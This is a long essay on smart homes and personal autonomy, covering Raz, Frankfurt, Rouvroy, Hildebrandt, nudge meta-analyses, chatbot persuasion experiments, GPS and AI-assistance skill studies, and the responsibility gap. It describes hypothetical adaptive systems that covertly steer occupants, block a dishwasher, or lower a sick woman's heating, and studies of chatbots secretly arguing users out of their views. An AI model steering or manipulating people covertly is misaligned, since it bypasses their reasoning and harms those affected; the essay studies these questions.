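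Mills and Sætra do not conclude that people have dropped out of the process. People wrote the program, decided where to use it, gave it an objective, chose which parts of the arrangement it could change, and shaped the data it learned from. For the dishwasher, the choice of what the program could change matters most. The manufacturer could not have known which families would lose sight of the button, but it could see that one of its three layouts hid the button, and it could have left that layout out.

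### Three conditions for running one's own life

Whether any of this damages a person's autonomy depends on what autonomy requires. On the widely used account in Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), an autonomous person is part author of her own life. The legal philosopher argued that this requires the mental abilities to form and carry out plans, an adequate range of options, and independence, by which he meant freedom from coercion and manipulation.

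The smart home does not obviously threaten the first condition, at least in the short run. The owner of a fridge that orders milk can still plan as well as before, though she may lose the habit over the years. A device that keeps track of things may even allow someone with a failing memory to plan again.

Raz's second condition, an adequate range of options, depends on the importance of the options and not just their number. He imagined a man who has fallen into a pit with enough food to live on. The man can endlessly choose when to eat or whether to scratch his ear, but none of these choices is important. A television that hides one programme out of thousands hardly affects the adequacy of anyone's options. The same is true of each further programme it hides, so the range can become inadequate without any single removal having made it so. An option can also matter a great deal to one person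 even if hardly anyone else uses it. A designer who looks only at average use could miss how much a "warmer" button matters to a frail man in a cold flat.

Independence is the hardest condition to apply. Raz held that coercion reduces a person's options, while manipulation interferes with how she reaches decisions or forms preferences. According to *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people*, the usual scheme in bioethics is looser and counts everything between rational argument and force as manipulation. That would make every default manipulative, including the one on a plain washing machine, so the scheme cannot help much in deciding which defaults are wrong.

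Raz's version distinguishes between the four household cases better. The dishwasher's visible default leaves the father free to think about when he wants clean plates. The slowly cooling thermostat comes closest to manipulation, because it changes his preference in a way he never gets to consider. Yet manipulation normally needs a manipulator, and part of what Raz objected to was the disrespect one person shows another by treating her as something to be steered. If software found the half-degree step by trial and error, perhaps nobody showed the father disrespect.

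The occupant seems to have lost some independence even though no engineer planned his preference for a cool room, since he would have it for the same bad reason if one had. It is therefore more sensible to split the condition of independence in two. The first part concerns how his preference came about, whoever or whatever caused it. The second concerns whether somebody has also insulted him, which depends on what people at the company knew and intended.

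### An intervener who waits

In 1969 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt published *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, a short paper that bears on environments which act on predictions. It disputes the principle that a person is responsible for an action only if he could have done otherwise. In Frankfurt's example, a man called Black wants another man, Jones, to do a certain thing, but would rather keep this hidden. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If he sees that Jones is going to decide against it, he will step in and make sure that Jones decides in favour. Jones decides in favour for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Frankfurt argued that Jones could not have done otherwise, yet is as responsible as he would have been if Black had not been ready to intervene.

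A dishwasher's software could do what Black does in Frankfurt's example. Suppose the software schedules the machine for 2 a.m. and monitors for signs that the father is about to start it earlier. If it detects any, it displays an update notice and blocks the machine until then. On Monday he decides to wait because electricity is cheaper at night, and the software does nothing. On Tuesday he wants the plates for supper, and the software blocks the machine. By Frankfurt's reasoning, only Monday's delay was the father's own doing, even though he could not have run the machine earlier on either day.

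Black, however, knows what Jones is about to do, while software can only predict it. In a hypothetical 100 evenings, the father would have waited on 70 and started the dishwasher early on 30. The software prevents 27 of the 30 early starts, but it also blocks the machine on 7 of the evenings when he was going to wait. The dishwasher therefore runs at night 97 times. He chose this on 63 of those evenings, and on the other 34 the panel blocked the machine before he could choose. The record of washes shows the 97 night runs but not which of them he chose.

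The guesswork also relates to a well-known objection to Frankfurt, raised by David Widerker, Robert Kane and others. Black must rely on some sign of what Jones will decide. If the sign guarantees the decision, something had already settled it, and people who think freedom requires an open future will deny that Jones was free in the first place. If the sign does not guarantee it, Jones could still have decided otherwise. Household software relies on signs of the second kind, so there is always a small chance that the father will decide something it did not predict. But it would be odd to make his freedom depend on the software's error rate, because he would then become less free each time the company made the software more accurate.

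Frankfurt's case supports only the conclusion that people remain responsible for choices that a system monitored but did not influence. Someone who leaves the heating on all day is not excused because the thermostat would have turned it on anyway. But Black waits to see what the person will decide, while most pre-emptive environments act first. The panel shows the preselected time every evening, whatever the father was going to do, and the television removes the news before the grandmother has thought about watching anything. Frankfurt's argument does not cover these systems because they influence the decisions people make.

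Responsibility also differs from freedom. Delft Design for Values (2025) distinguishes autonomy as agency, a person's capacity to make intentional decisions, from autonomy as freedom, which is a political demand. On Monday the father exercised his agency. Philosophers in the republican tradition, which Philip Pettit has done most to revive, would still call him unfree, because a company could have stopped him at will, though it had no occasion to. Their view is more persuasive when applied to a landlord who can lock a tenant's heating remotely, but so far has not, than when applied to a dishwasher.

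### The case that people have always lived this way

Before central heating, families in cold countries spent winter evenings together in the one room with a fire. Radiators let children go upstairs and shut their doors, which changed how much families talked and what parents knew about their children. No heating engineer intended this. People who grew up with radiators want their own rooms, and few of them feel they were manipulated into wanting them.

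The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek has made the best-known argument of this kind, which he calls technological mediation. His standard example is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. The scan shows the foetus as a possible patient, separate from the mother, and turns expectant parents into people who must decide what to do if something is wrong. Declining the scan is now a decision as well. The scan creates these choices without pushing parents towards a particular answer. If technology shapes people this deeply, there is no chooser free of its influence for anyone to protect. Verbeek concludes that freedom depends on how people relate to this influence rather than on its absence, and that this includes noticing what a device does to them and deciding how to live with it.

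Other contributors to the 2011 collection on autonomic computing reached similar conclusions. By Coeckelbergh's account, Don Ihde saw people and technology as interpreting each other. The device tries to predict and influence its users, while they try to work out what it "thinks" of them and wants from them. Jos de Mul and Bibi van den Berg saw the smart home as an addition to the many things that already control people, including parents, customs and clocks. More recently, Cavalli makes a similar argument in *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, calling the idea that humans are absolutely self-sovereign a fantasy.

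A thermostat has to start at some temperature, and a dishwasher's panel has to put some button first, so nobody could build a device that avoids steering its users altogether. On this view, it is better to accept that designers shape behaviour and argue about whether they do it well than to object to all steering.

This seems right but incomplete, and Yeung accepts most of it. She cites Verbeek to support her own argument that networked technology shapes how people see themselves, but she draws a different conclusion from his. She reasons that if people depend so heavily on their surroundings, it matters a great deal who controls those surroundings and for whose profit, and nothing in the history of the hearth contradicts this.

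The continuity argument also implies that if freedom lies in how a person relates to an influence, she must be able to find out that the influence exists. Some smart homes fail this test. A family could see that the fire kept them in one room, and could complain or buy a second stove. The grandmother does not know that the television could have offered her a local news programme. The imbalance that Hildebrandt described is also a problem for Ihde's mutual interpretation.

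### Handing things over on purpose

So far the resident has mostly lost something, but people also hand decisions to machines so that they can attend to other things. De Mul (2010), in *Moral Machines*, describes three stages of handing moral matters over. In the first, designers build a value into a thing. In the second, people leave the means to machines, and in the third they leave the goals to them as well. A pill box that will not open twice in one day might belong to the first stage. A system that manages someone's medicines to a target set by her doctor would belong to the second, and one that also sets the target would belong to the third. De Mul argues that such outsourcing need not undermine moral autonomy and may enhance it. A woman who asks her house to refuse takeaway orders after ten at night loses an option by her own choice.

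To find out how people see this, *Strangers in the Room* (Seymour, Binns and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 120 British owners of smart devices and interviewed 15 people who had used them. The interviewees laid cards naming abilities such as "learns" or "delegation" beside pictures of devices, then said which cards they would take away to feel more comfortable. They were happiest to let devices keep watch. One described a friend whose mother had early dementia. At eleven one night a sensor reported that the mother had gone to bed with her front door open, so the friend could ask a neighbour to shut it. Without the sensor, the mother might have had to accept much more intrusive help.

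Interviewees were warier when a device would act on a guess about what they wanted. One man thought he might unexpectedly find rotting food on his doorstep, and added that buying something last weekend did not mean he wanted it this week. Others disliked voice assistants that made it easier to buy from one shop than from its competitors. Interviewees worried less about simple tasks with clear limits, which one compared to a direct debit.

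Seymour and colleagues explain the mixture with Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative liberty (freedom from interference) and positive liberty (the ability to control one's own life). Delegation can reduce negative liberty while increasing positive liberty. The direct debit suggests a simpler explanation, that the interviewees accepted a device that carried out a decision they had already made but disliked one that made the decision for them. This fits most of what they said.

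The cards implied more choice about this than there was. The interviewees tended to think that they had to take a device with all of its features or do without it. The strongest examples of delegation enlarging someone's life were about people other than the interviewees. The interviewees most readily approved of monitoring for elderly relatives, and the researchers admit that they said little about what those relatives might want. The daughter in the story clearly gained something, and the mother probably did too, although nobody interviewed her.

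### A covert chatbot and an open one

How much this matters depends on how strongly hidden influence works, and the best recent measurement suggests it can be weak. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second group used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

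Eight weeks of covert argument moved people's attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely views vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the covert argument produced a shift of 1 percentage point and the open conversation a shift of 21.

The effect of an open conversation partly fades, but probably not enough to close that gap. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which tested different models and issues, found that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained after a month. If the 21 points faded at the same rate, about 8 would remain.

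This casts some doubt on the idea that steering works best when people are unaware of it. People may give an argument more thought when they know they are having one. Personalisation also seems to add less than Yeung supposed. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that tailoring a political message to its reader made it much more persuasive than a generic message.

A difference of one point can matter. The chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed, so its effects on the public as a whole would partly cancel out. If a company pushed everyone in the same direction, the effects would not cancel out, and in a country with 150 million voters, one per cent is 1.5 million people. The result also depends on how often the subject came up. In a study in *Science Advances*, it was sure to come up because 2,500 participants wrote about issues such as the death penalty with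 help from a biased AI. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* reports that their views moved towards the AI's position, and that warning them about the bias, before or afterwards, made no difference.

Feeds resemble choice architecture more than arguments do, because they work by changing what people see first. In a 2025 experiment in *Science*, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 users of X for ten days during the 2024 American election campaign. Users who saw fewer posts hostile to the other party became about two points warmer towards it on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more became about two points colder. These shifts are small, but the experiment was short and the extension only changed the order of posts that other people had written.

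Chatbots already adjust what they show in a similar way. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit in which 160 Americans asked their own ChatGPT accounts the same questions just before the November midterms, with the memory feature on and off. With memory on, the answers leaned 0.10 standard deviations further towards the user's own party. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright, so the slant came mostly from what the answers emphasised. The audit did not measure whether the answers affected anyone's vote.

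### The argument over nudges

Nudges have a much longer experimental record, and researchers disagree about what it shows. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) combined 447 measured effects. These came from 212 publications, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026). On average, nudges changed behaviour by 0.43 standard deviations, a respectable effect for such an inexpensive intervention.

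But journals prefer striking results, and researchers often don't publish disappointing ones, so the average effect in published studies tends to be too high. Mertens and colleagues had judged this bias to be moderate. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected for it with a different statistical method and found no evidence that nudges worked.

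*The Power and Peril of Precise vs. Round Health Message Interventions* cites research in which nudges reported in academic journals had an average effect of 8.7 per cent, compared with 1.4 per cent for those run by government and private "nudge units". The nudge units' figure is probably the better guide to the effect of an ordinary nudge.

However, it may be a mistake to look for one average effect. The research-methods blog Data Colada used the Mertens paper to criticise the practice of averaging such different studies. The mean effect of a smaller plate, a reminder letter and automatic pension enrolment does not describe any of them, and some nudges could work very well even if the average were near zero.

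Defaults are the most likely exception, and they are also what a smart home uses most. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* estimates their average effect at 0.58 standard deviations. But that estimate is based on only 14 observations, so the plausible range is 0.17 to 1.00, and publication bias could have inflated the estimate too.

### Why a thermostat is not an opinion

None of the experiments on political views tested a default setting in a home, and there are good reasons not to apply their results to one. To change someone's opinion, a chatbot has to overcome what she already believes, whereas a thermostat that starts at 19° can affect how warm her home is without changing any belief. The resident may still think 21° is ideal but sit in a room at 19° because she is busy or because somebody else usually adjusts the heating.

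Many sources also influence political opinions, including newspapers, friends and opponents, while most homes have only one heating system. A study of how a chatbot changes opinions questions the person who talked to it, but a default setting affects everyone in the house, including children and guests. A one-point shift in opinion may never lead to any action, whereas a default that makes a room one degree colder affects the people in it every hour.

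In an experiment published in 2013, Zachary Brown and colleagues changed the default thermostat settings in offices of the OECD, an international economic organisation, and recorded the temperatures staff chose over six winter weeks. Lowering the default by 1°C lowered the chosen temperature by an average of 0.38°C, so staff undid more than half of the change but left the rest in place. Lowering the default by 2°C had a smaller effect, presumably because more people noticed the cold and turned the heating up.

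The thermostats in that experiment did not learn, and a family paying its own gas bill may behave differently from office workers. But the experiment found that the default had the most effect on people who had seldom adjusted their thermostats before it began, and a learning thermostat has the least information about those people.

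## What happens to reasoning when surroundings adjust without asking

A family with a baby lives above the common room in a block of flats. The manager could put up a notice asking people to leave by ten so that the baby can sleep. Anyone who reads it can consider whether the reason is good. A resident might point out that the family is away until Sunday, and the manager would have to answer her or look unreasonable.

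Suppose instead that software runs the building and has been set up to reduce noise complaints. It finds that the common room is quieter when the lights are low and begins dimming them at half past nine. People yawn and go to bed. The baby sleeps just as well, but nobody has told the residents anything they could accept or reject. If a friend asked why they left, they would truthfully say they were tired.

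The door is still open and they could have stayed, so they have lost no options. But they have lost an occasion to think about whether to go, and Antoinette Rouvroy's argument about reasoning starts from losses like this.

### Data behaviourism

Rouvroy (2013), in *The end(s) of critique*, uses the term *data behaviourism* for predicting what people will want or do from recorded data alone, without considering their motives or what they say about themselves.

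1. Software builds profiles from correlations. It does not need to establish why two things go together. In the common room, low light goes with quiet, and it makes no difference what the residents were talking about.
2. People treat the profiles as something discovered in the data. A manager who writes a rule may have to defend it, but nobody has to defend a discovery.
3. The system acts on the profile in real time. Laboratories and courts put claims to a test, which takes time and requires people or things to appear and be examined. The lights dim before any such test could take place.
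4. The person therefore never has to give an account of herself. The system uses scraps of data about her and patterns across many people, and it can do its work without her explanation.

Rouvroy doubts that a perfectly rational, self-governing individual ever existed, so she does not think software is destroying one. She calls this individual a useful fiction that the law needs. On her view, people become subjects partly by explaining themselves to others. A driver who tells a court why he was speeding may be wrong about his own motives, but he has to put them into words and take a position on what he did.

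This is why Rouvroy defends the law's slowness. A driver can break a speed limit and risk a fine, and a court can question him afterwards. A car that cannot exceed the limit removes that decision. In *The Digital Regime of Truth* (Rouvroy and Stiegler, 2016), she says that profiling affects people "at the level of reflex rather than at the level of reflexivity".

### Which steps depend on the facts

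The first three steps are mainly empirical claims that hold for some systems and not others. The first step was a fair description of most profiling in 2013, and it still fits a learning thermostat, but not an assistant that asks its user what she would like to drink and records her answer.

The second step concerns how people see profiles, and Rouvroy offers no survey to support it. But one of her examples suggests that people may not challenge profiles even when nobody believes they are objective. A judge deciding whether to release a prisoner may receive a computer's estimate of the risk that he will reoffend. If she releases him despite a high estimate and he commits another crime, people will hold her personally responsible, so she has a reason to follow the estimate even if she doubts it.

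The third step's claim that nobody tests these systems is too strong, because companies test them constantly. Hildebrandt (2016), in *Law as Information in the Era of Data-Driven Agency*, describes A/B testing, in which a website shows half its visitors one version of a page and half another, then keeps the version that gets the better response. She expected the method to spread to physical surroundings. Rouvroy's answer is that such tests establish only whether a system achieves its aim. In the common room, a test could compare the number of complaints under bright and dim lights, but it would not address whether the residents ought to leave. Rouvroy seems right, so the third step should say instead that the tests leave out the people affected.

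The fourth step is mostly conceptual. If giving an account means answering someone who has asked for one, residents have no occasion to give one to a system that never asks. They could still discuss the lights over breakfast and demand an explanation from the manager, but only if they first noticed the dimming and suspected that it had a purpose.

Rouvroy deliberately sets aside whether the predictions are accurate. This is reasonable for her fourth step, because perfect predictions would also remove the need to ask people. But accuracy does affect how much reasoning people lose, since occupants get plenty of practice in objecting when a house keeps getting things wrong. Her argument therefore applies most strongly to systems that work well or whose mistakes are too small to notice. She adds in a note that when a system prevents the behaviour it predicts, nobody can tell how often the prediction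 was false.

### Guessing what the house expects

Hildebrandt's worry in *Slaves to Big Data. Or Are We?* (2013) starts from double contingency, the way people anticipate each other's expectations. She traces this to early childhood. When she points to a girl and says "you are Sally", then to herself and says "I am Mireille", the girl at first calls herself "you". Eventually Sally understands that she is "you" to Hildebrandt and "I" to herself. She can then see herself from someone else's position, work out what that person expects of her, and surprise them.

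Adults rely on this ability whenever they consider how a remark will sound. A tenant who knows the manager thinks she is noisy can apologise, argue or buy a rug. If the building's software has classed her as likely to be noisy, she probably does not know there is anything to correct.

Someone in a smart home also has less control over what she reveals. Delacroix and Veale (2019) argue in *Smart Technologies and Our Sense of Self* that ethical agency needs a gap between the self a person presents and the self she conceals. She can hide a bad mood from her guests, but a motion sensor may still record her pacing at three in the morning.

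Some people do manage to guess how a machine will respond to them. The Nest owner in Arizona who walked past his thermostat every hour had worked out that it treated stillness as absence. Hildebrandt wants people to get better at this, but she also asks whether it might make them more machine-like. Machines can use only what sensors and software can record, so people who adapt to them may lose some of the useful ambiguity of ordinary speech. She gives no evidence that this is happening.

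Hildebrandt and Rouvroy disagree about how hidden profiling affects conformity. Rouvroy thinks it may produce less conformity than visible surveillance does, because people cannot adjust to a norm they cannot see. Hildebrandt thinks the same invisibility prevents people from answering back.

An experiment with chatbots gives some support to the idea that people respond differently when they know the other side's aim. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's intention to persuade reduced its influence on all 60 British policy issues tested, by an estimated 2 points or more on each. The statistical method draws the estimates towards their average, so this is weaker evidence than 60 independent results would be. The researchers had also picked issues on which chatbots were known to be persuasive. Still, a notice reading "we dim these lights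 so that you will leave" might well reduce the lights' influence in a similar way.

### Autonomic and autonomous thinking

Hildebrandt calls thinking that goes on outside awareness *autonomic*, the word IBM used for its self-managing computers. Most of what a practised driver does is autonomic. In her account, the interplay between autonomic and conscious thought makes an action *autonomous*, and conscious thought need not come first or always be in charge.

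Breathing is a rough analogy. People usually breathe without thinking about it, but a swimmer can notice her breathing and hold her breath. If she could neither notice nor change it, breathing would be something that happened to her.

Hildebrandt compares autonomic computing to a second nervous system outside the body, which adjusts a person's surroundings in ways she cannot consciously access or directly control. The comparison is helpful, but it leaves out that a person's own nervous system serves only her, whereas the software in a block of flats works towards a target that the landlord or manufacturer has set.

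### The case for leaving things to habit

A good reply to both writers is that people reason very little about most of what they do. *Creatures of Habit* (2014), a blog summary of the psychologist David Neal's work, reports that people repeat about 45 per cent of their behaviour daily in the same setting. Neal thinks most of these habits are good. A woman who puts her keys in the same bowl every evening once had a reason for it, and the habit still serves that purpose after she has stopped thinking about it.

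Reasoning may depend on habit. The foreword to a book on habit and ethics by the legal philosopher Sylvie Delacroix argues that habits and dispositions determine what people regard as reasonable. If so, surroundings that shape habits also shape reasoning, rather than interfering with a faculty that would otherwise work independently.

On this view, handing over routine decisions frees attention for important ones. A father who no longer has to think about the boiler can help his son with an essay. *Are ambient smart environments sufficient for developing good habits?* describes a more ambitious hope among supporters of such environments, that a room could introduce just enough uncertainty to disrupt a bad habit and guide its occupant towards a healthier one.

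Rouvroy does not ask people to deliberate about everything, though the reply is strong against anyone who does. She can accept that a driver speeds out of habit, because a court can still ask him about it later. Neal's defence of habits also depends on how they form. Habits tend to serve people's goals because people form them while pursuing those goals. The residents' habit of going to bed at ten formed as the building adjusted to reduce complaints, so although it may suit them, its origin does not make that likely.

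Much of the disagreement depends on whether people who hand over a task become worse at it and whether they still notice when they should step in. Researchers can measure both. A family that forgets about its heating for years but reacts as soon as something goes wrong has lost very little.

### Drivers who follow directions

Navigation aids are a good place to look for lost skills because many people have used them for years. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, with no GPS (satellite navigation) to help them.

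In one test, the drivers explored a virtual maze with twelve paths leading from a central platform. Landmarks such as pyramids and a pond surrounded the maze. The drivers faced two neighbouring paths at a time and had to learn which one held an object. Some learned a rule, such as "when I see the pyramids, go left". Others learned where the path lay in relation to the landmarks. The researchers then paired each path with its other neighbour, so that the correct path might now be on the right. Drivers who had learned only the rule tended to choose the wrong path.

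Drivers with more lifetime GPS use did somewhat worse on the first of these re-paired trials, with a correlation of −0.22. In a second maze they noticed fewer landmarks (−0.26) and drew poorer maps (−0.22). These associations are small, with GPS use accounting for roughly 5 to 7 per cent of the differences between drivers on each measure. Lifetime use was clearly related to only five of the eleven measures and was unrelated to how quickly people learned the mazes.

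About three years later, 13 of the drivers came back. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more on one of the re-paired trials (correlation −0.68) and in drawing maps (−0.52). With so few people, the first correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.91 and −0.10.

It is also possible that people who use GPS more had poorer spatial memory to begin with. Dahmani and Bohbot argue against this by noting that heavy users did not rate their own sense of direction any lower. But those ratings were a poor guide to performance, so they cannot show that heavy users started out with normal ability. The ratings were unrelated to any result in the second maze, and in the first, people who rated themselves highly learned faster but did worse on the re-paired trials.

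By contrast, *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* found that older people who relied more on GPS did no worse on objective tests, although they thought they had a worse sense of direction. This may be because they learned to find their way before GPS became common, and an established skill may survive better than one people never had to practise.

In *GPS Use and Navigation Ability*, Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024) combined the available studies. They found that GPS helped people reach their destinations efficiently, but that using it was associated with poorer mental maps and a weaker perceived sense of direction. They judged 69 per cent of the studies to be at high risk of bias.

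Better evidence supports a more modest effect. In experiments that Dahmani and Bohbot cite, people who followed GPS along a route learned less about that route than people who used a map or had no aid. A person can miss out on this knowledge of a place without any decline in her general ability to navigate. The equivalent at home would be a family that has never learned which room loses heat fastest because the heating has always compensated.

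### Answers on request

Experiments with AI assistants can establish cause more firmly, because researchers decide at random who gets help. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 people. One group worked on a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and the other worked without it. The researchers had already given GPT-5 the answers to the fraction problems. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and both groups faced the same three problems alone. Participants could skip any of these, and wrong answers carried no penalty.

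| Experiment | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People in the AI group solved fewer problems in every experiment. They also skipped more, although the difference in the second experiment was small enough to be due to chance.

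The first result probably overstates the effect. The researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants who had an assistant could pass by copying its answers. In the second experiment, everyone took a short test beforehand without AI, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The researchers also gave the control group a sidebar and then took it away, so that both groups lost something.

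How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61 per cent said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they later solved 65 per cent of the problems without it. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group. People chose how to use the assistant, so the less motivated may have been more likely to ask for answers.

A session of 10 to 15 minutes is too short for anyone to forget how to subtract fractions. The control group had just practised on a dozen problems while many in the AI group were copying, so part of the gap is likely due to the practice the AI group missed. Liu and colleagues suggest that people also get used to having answers in seconds and that working alone then feels harder, much as the man who gets used to a cool room finds an ordinary one stuffy. The researchers tested people immediately, so nobody knows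 whether the effect would have lasted until the next day. They also gave the AI group nothing else to do with the effort it saved, though defenders of habit would expect the benefit to come from that other activity.

Longer studies have found similar results. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Bastani and others in which school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. The harm was smaller with a version designed to guide students instead of just giving them answers.

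The study most relevant to the question of noticing is Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which looked at colonoscopies in Polish clinics that had introduced software to mark suspicious growths on the screen. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in about 28 per cent of examinations before the software was introduced, and in about 22 per cent of those done without it afterwards. The doctors may have come to rely on the marks to tell them where to look. But the study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could also explain the drop.

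### Drift as a hypothesis

Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) propose that many small exchanges with an adaptive system could gradually change how people think (*Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*). *Cognitive drift* is a slow change in what people believe, how confident they are, or what they accept as evidence. *Behavioural drift* is the matching change in what they do, such as checking fewer answers or delegating more tasks.

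They expect it to happen through a loop. A person's existing beliefs affect what she asks, the assistant adapts its answers to her, and she leaves more of the checking to it. She then asks a narrower range of questions and becomes more confident without having learned anything new. She is unlikely to notice, because people judge their understanding partly by how easily things come to them, and a fluent assistant makes them come easily. Others in her household may then lower their standards of evidence too, even if they never use the assistant.

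This is a framework for research and contains no new data. It has the same baseline problem as attempts to measure changes in taste, since nobody can observe how the person would otherwise have thought. The experiment in which eight weeks of covert argument barely moved political opinions is not a fair test of the framework, because the chatbot argued against what people believed, while Lopez-Lopez and colleagues are mainly concerned with assistants that agree. A fair test would randomly assign people to an agreeable assistant, a more challenging one or none, and follow them for a year or more.

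### Rooms that never speak

Lopez-Lopez and colleagues conjecture that their framework applies to many AI-mediated environments besides chatbots. Some of the chatbot findings probably don't apply to a smart room that doesn't talk to its occupants, and others may understate the effects such a room can have.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), conversations with an AI shifted opinions by 12.9 percentage points at first, but by only 1.9 points when the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, long after the conversations had ended. The lights in the common room dim every night, so the fading effect of a single conversation is a poor guide to the effect of the lights.

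The results on skills transfer less well. People learn to do fractions through practice, but setting a thermostat takes little skill, and a family could relearn it in an afternoon. People using GPT-5 also knew that they were getting help and could choose to ask for a hint, but a resident cannot make that choice if she does not know that the system has adjusted her heating.

A silent environment therefore puts the ability to notice things most at risk. The colonoscopy software is a closer comparison than a chatbot because it only marks a screen, though even those marks are visible. The Nest owners often noticed when a room was too hot, even if they could not say why, but they had owned the thermostat for months at most.

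A manufacturer could test whether people who have lived with automation for longer take more or less time to correct its faults. It could recruit households that agreed in advance to occasional harmless faults, some new to automation and others with two years' experience of it. It could then turn the hall light off an hour early and record how long each household took to correct the fault. The results would need careful interpretation, because a household that did nothing might not have noticed the fault, or might have noticed it and assumed there was a reason for it.

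## Whether anyone can be blamed for what a system learned to do

A household may also leave a fault uncorrected because the only person at home is too ill to get up. Imagine a woman who lives alone. Her heating system lowers the temperature of each room in small steps to save gas, and it keeps any reduction that nobody reverses. In January she goes to bed with a chest infection, too weak to walk to the control panel in the hall. Over three weeks the system lowers her bedroom from 20°C to 14°C. The infection turns into pneumonia, and her doctor thinks the cold made it worse.

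Her son wants to know whose fault this is. He bought the system himself, as a present for her. The software did what its makers designed it to do, and none of them knew of her. She may be able to get compensation without proving that anyone was at fault, but that would not tell him who is to blame.

### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that in some cases like this one the right answer is nobody. His reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

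1. People deserve blame for what a machine does only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over it.
2. Nobody who makes or uses a machine that learns in use can fully predict or control what it will later do.
3. The machine itself cannot deserve blame.
4. Therefore, for some of the harm that such machines cause, nobody deserves blame.

Matthias says that an ordinary machine's operating manual transfers control from the maker to the user by specifying what the machine will do. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. If a man burns his house down with a candle that was burning normally, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode. Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that changes its own rules after it leaves the factory.

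Matthias's best example is a set of lifts that learn the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day they leave an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the best possible average, but it can't prove what one lift will do on a given afternoon. Nor can it remove all the errors before the sale, because the lifts learn by trial and error in the building. Society could refuse to use such machines, but Matthias thinks that is unrealistic. If it uses them, it faces a *responsibility gap*, where a learning system causes harm and no person seems to meet the conditions for blame. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons and concluded that armies should not use them.

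The cold bedroom seems to fit. No engineer chose 14°C, and the son did not know that the temperature was falling.

### What the makers could foresee

Much depends on what counts as predicting. Suppose the manufacturer has sold 200,000 of these systems, and in any winter one home in 2,000 has an occupant who is alone and too ill to object. Anyone at the company could have worked out that there would be about a hundred such people, though nobody there could have named the woman. The system is designed to treat each person's silence as consent, as Mozer's lights did.

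Matthias considers this reply in a footnote. He says it is no use knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance, because this does not guarantee that a particular lift will not go wrong. It gives no such guarantee, but blame seldom requires one. Nobody would excuse a man who throws bricks off a roof into a busy street just because he does not know whom he will hit.

In another footnote, Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers, but he calls this a different point. That point matters most to the son, who cares less about why the setting was 14°C on a particular night than about why anyone sold a system that could go that low without checking on the person in the room.

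This reply denies the premise that makers lack the relevant knowledge and control. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) generalise it in *The risks of autonomous machines*, where they hold that harm from autonomous machines is either blameless or indirectly the fault of designers, manufacturers or regulators. Blame is indirect when it attaches to an earlier choice. For example, people blame a drunk driver for setting off, even though he could no longer have braked in time. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp see the real problem as machines that carry a morally unacceptable level of risk.

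Matthias's remaining defence is that there may be no safer machine to sell. He thinks modern tasks are often too complex for fixed rules, and he may be right about sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building. But a heating system can learn freely above a fixed minimum. The World Health Organization proposes 18°C as a safe indoor temperature for the general population in cold seasons, and says ill or elderly people may need a higher one. Any programmer could have written a rule that no occupied bedroom goes below 18°C unless someone confirms it, and that rule would have kept the woman's room warmer.

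Matthias's argument is stronger when the makers have been careful. Suppose they build in the minimum temperature and test the system for two winters. In the third winter, it learns to save gas by heating the bedroom in short bursts. These make an old radiator bang at night, and the woman, half asleep, mistakes the noise for a knock at the door, gets up and breaks her hip. Nobody could reasonably have foreseen even this general kind of accident.

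### A gap or an accident?

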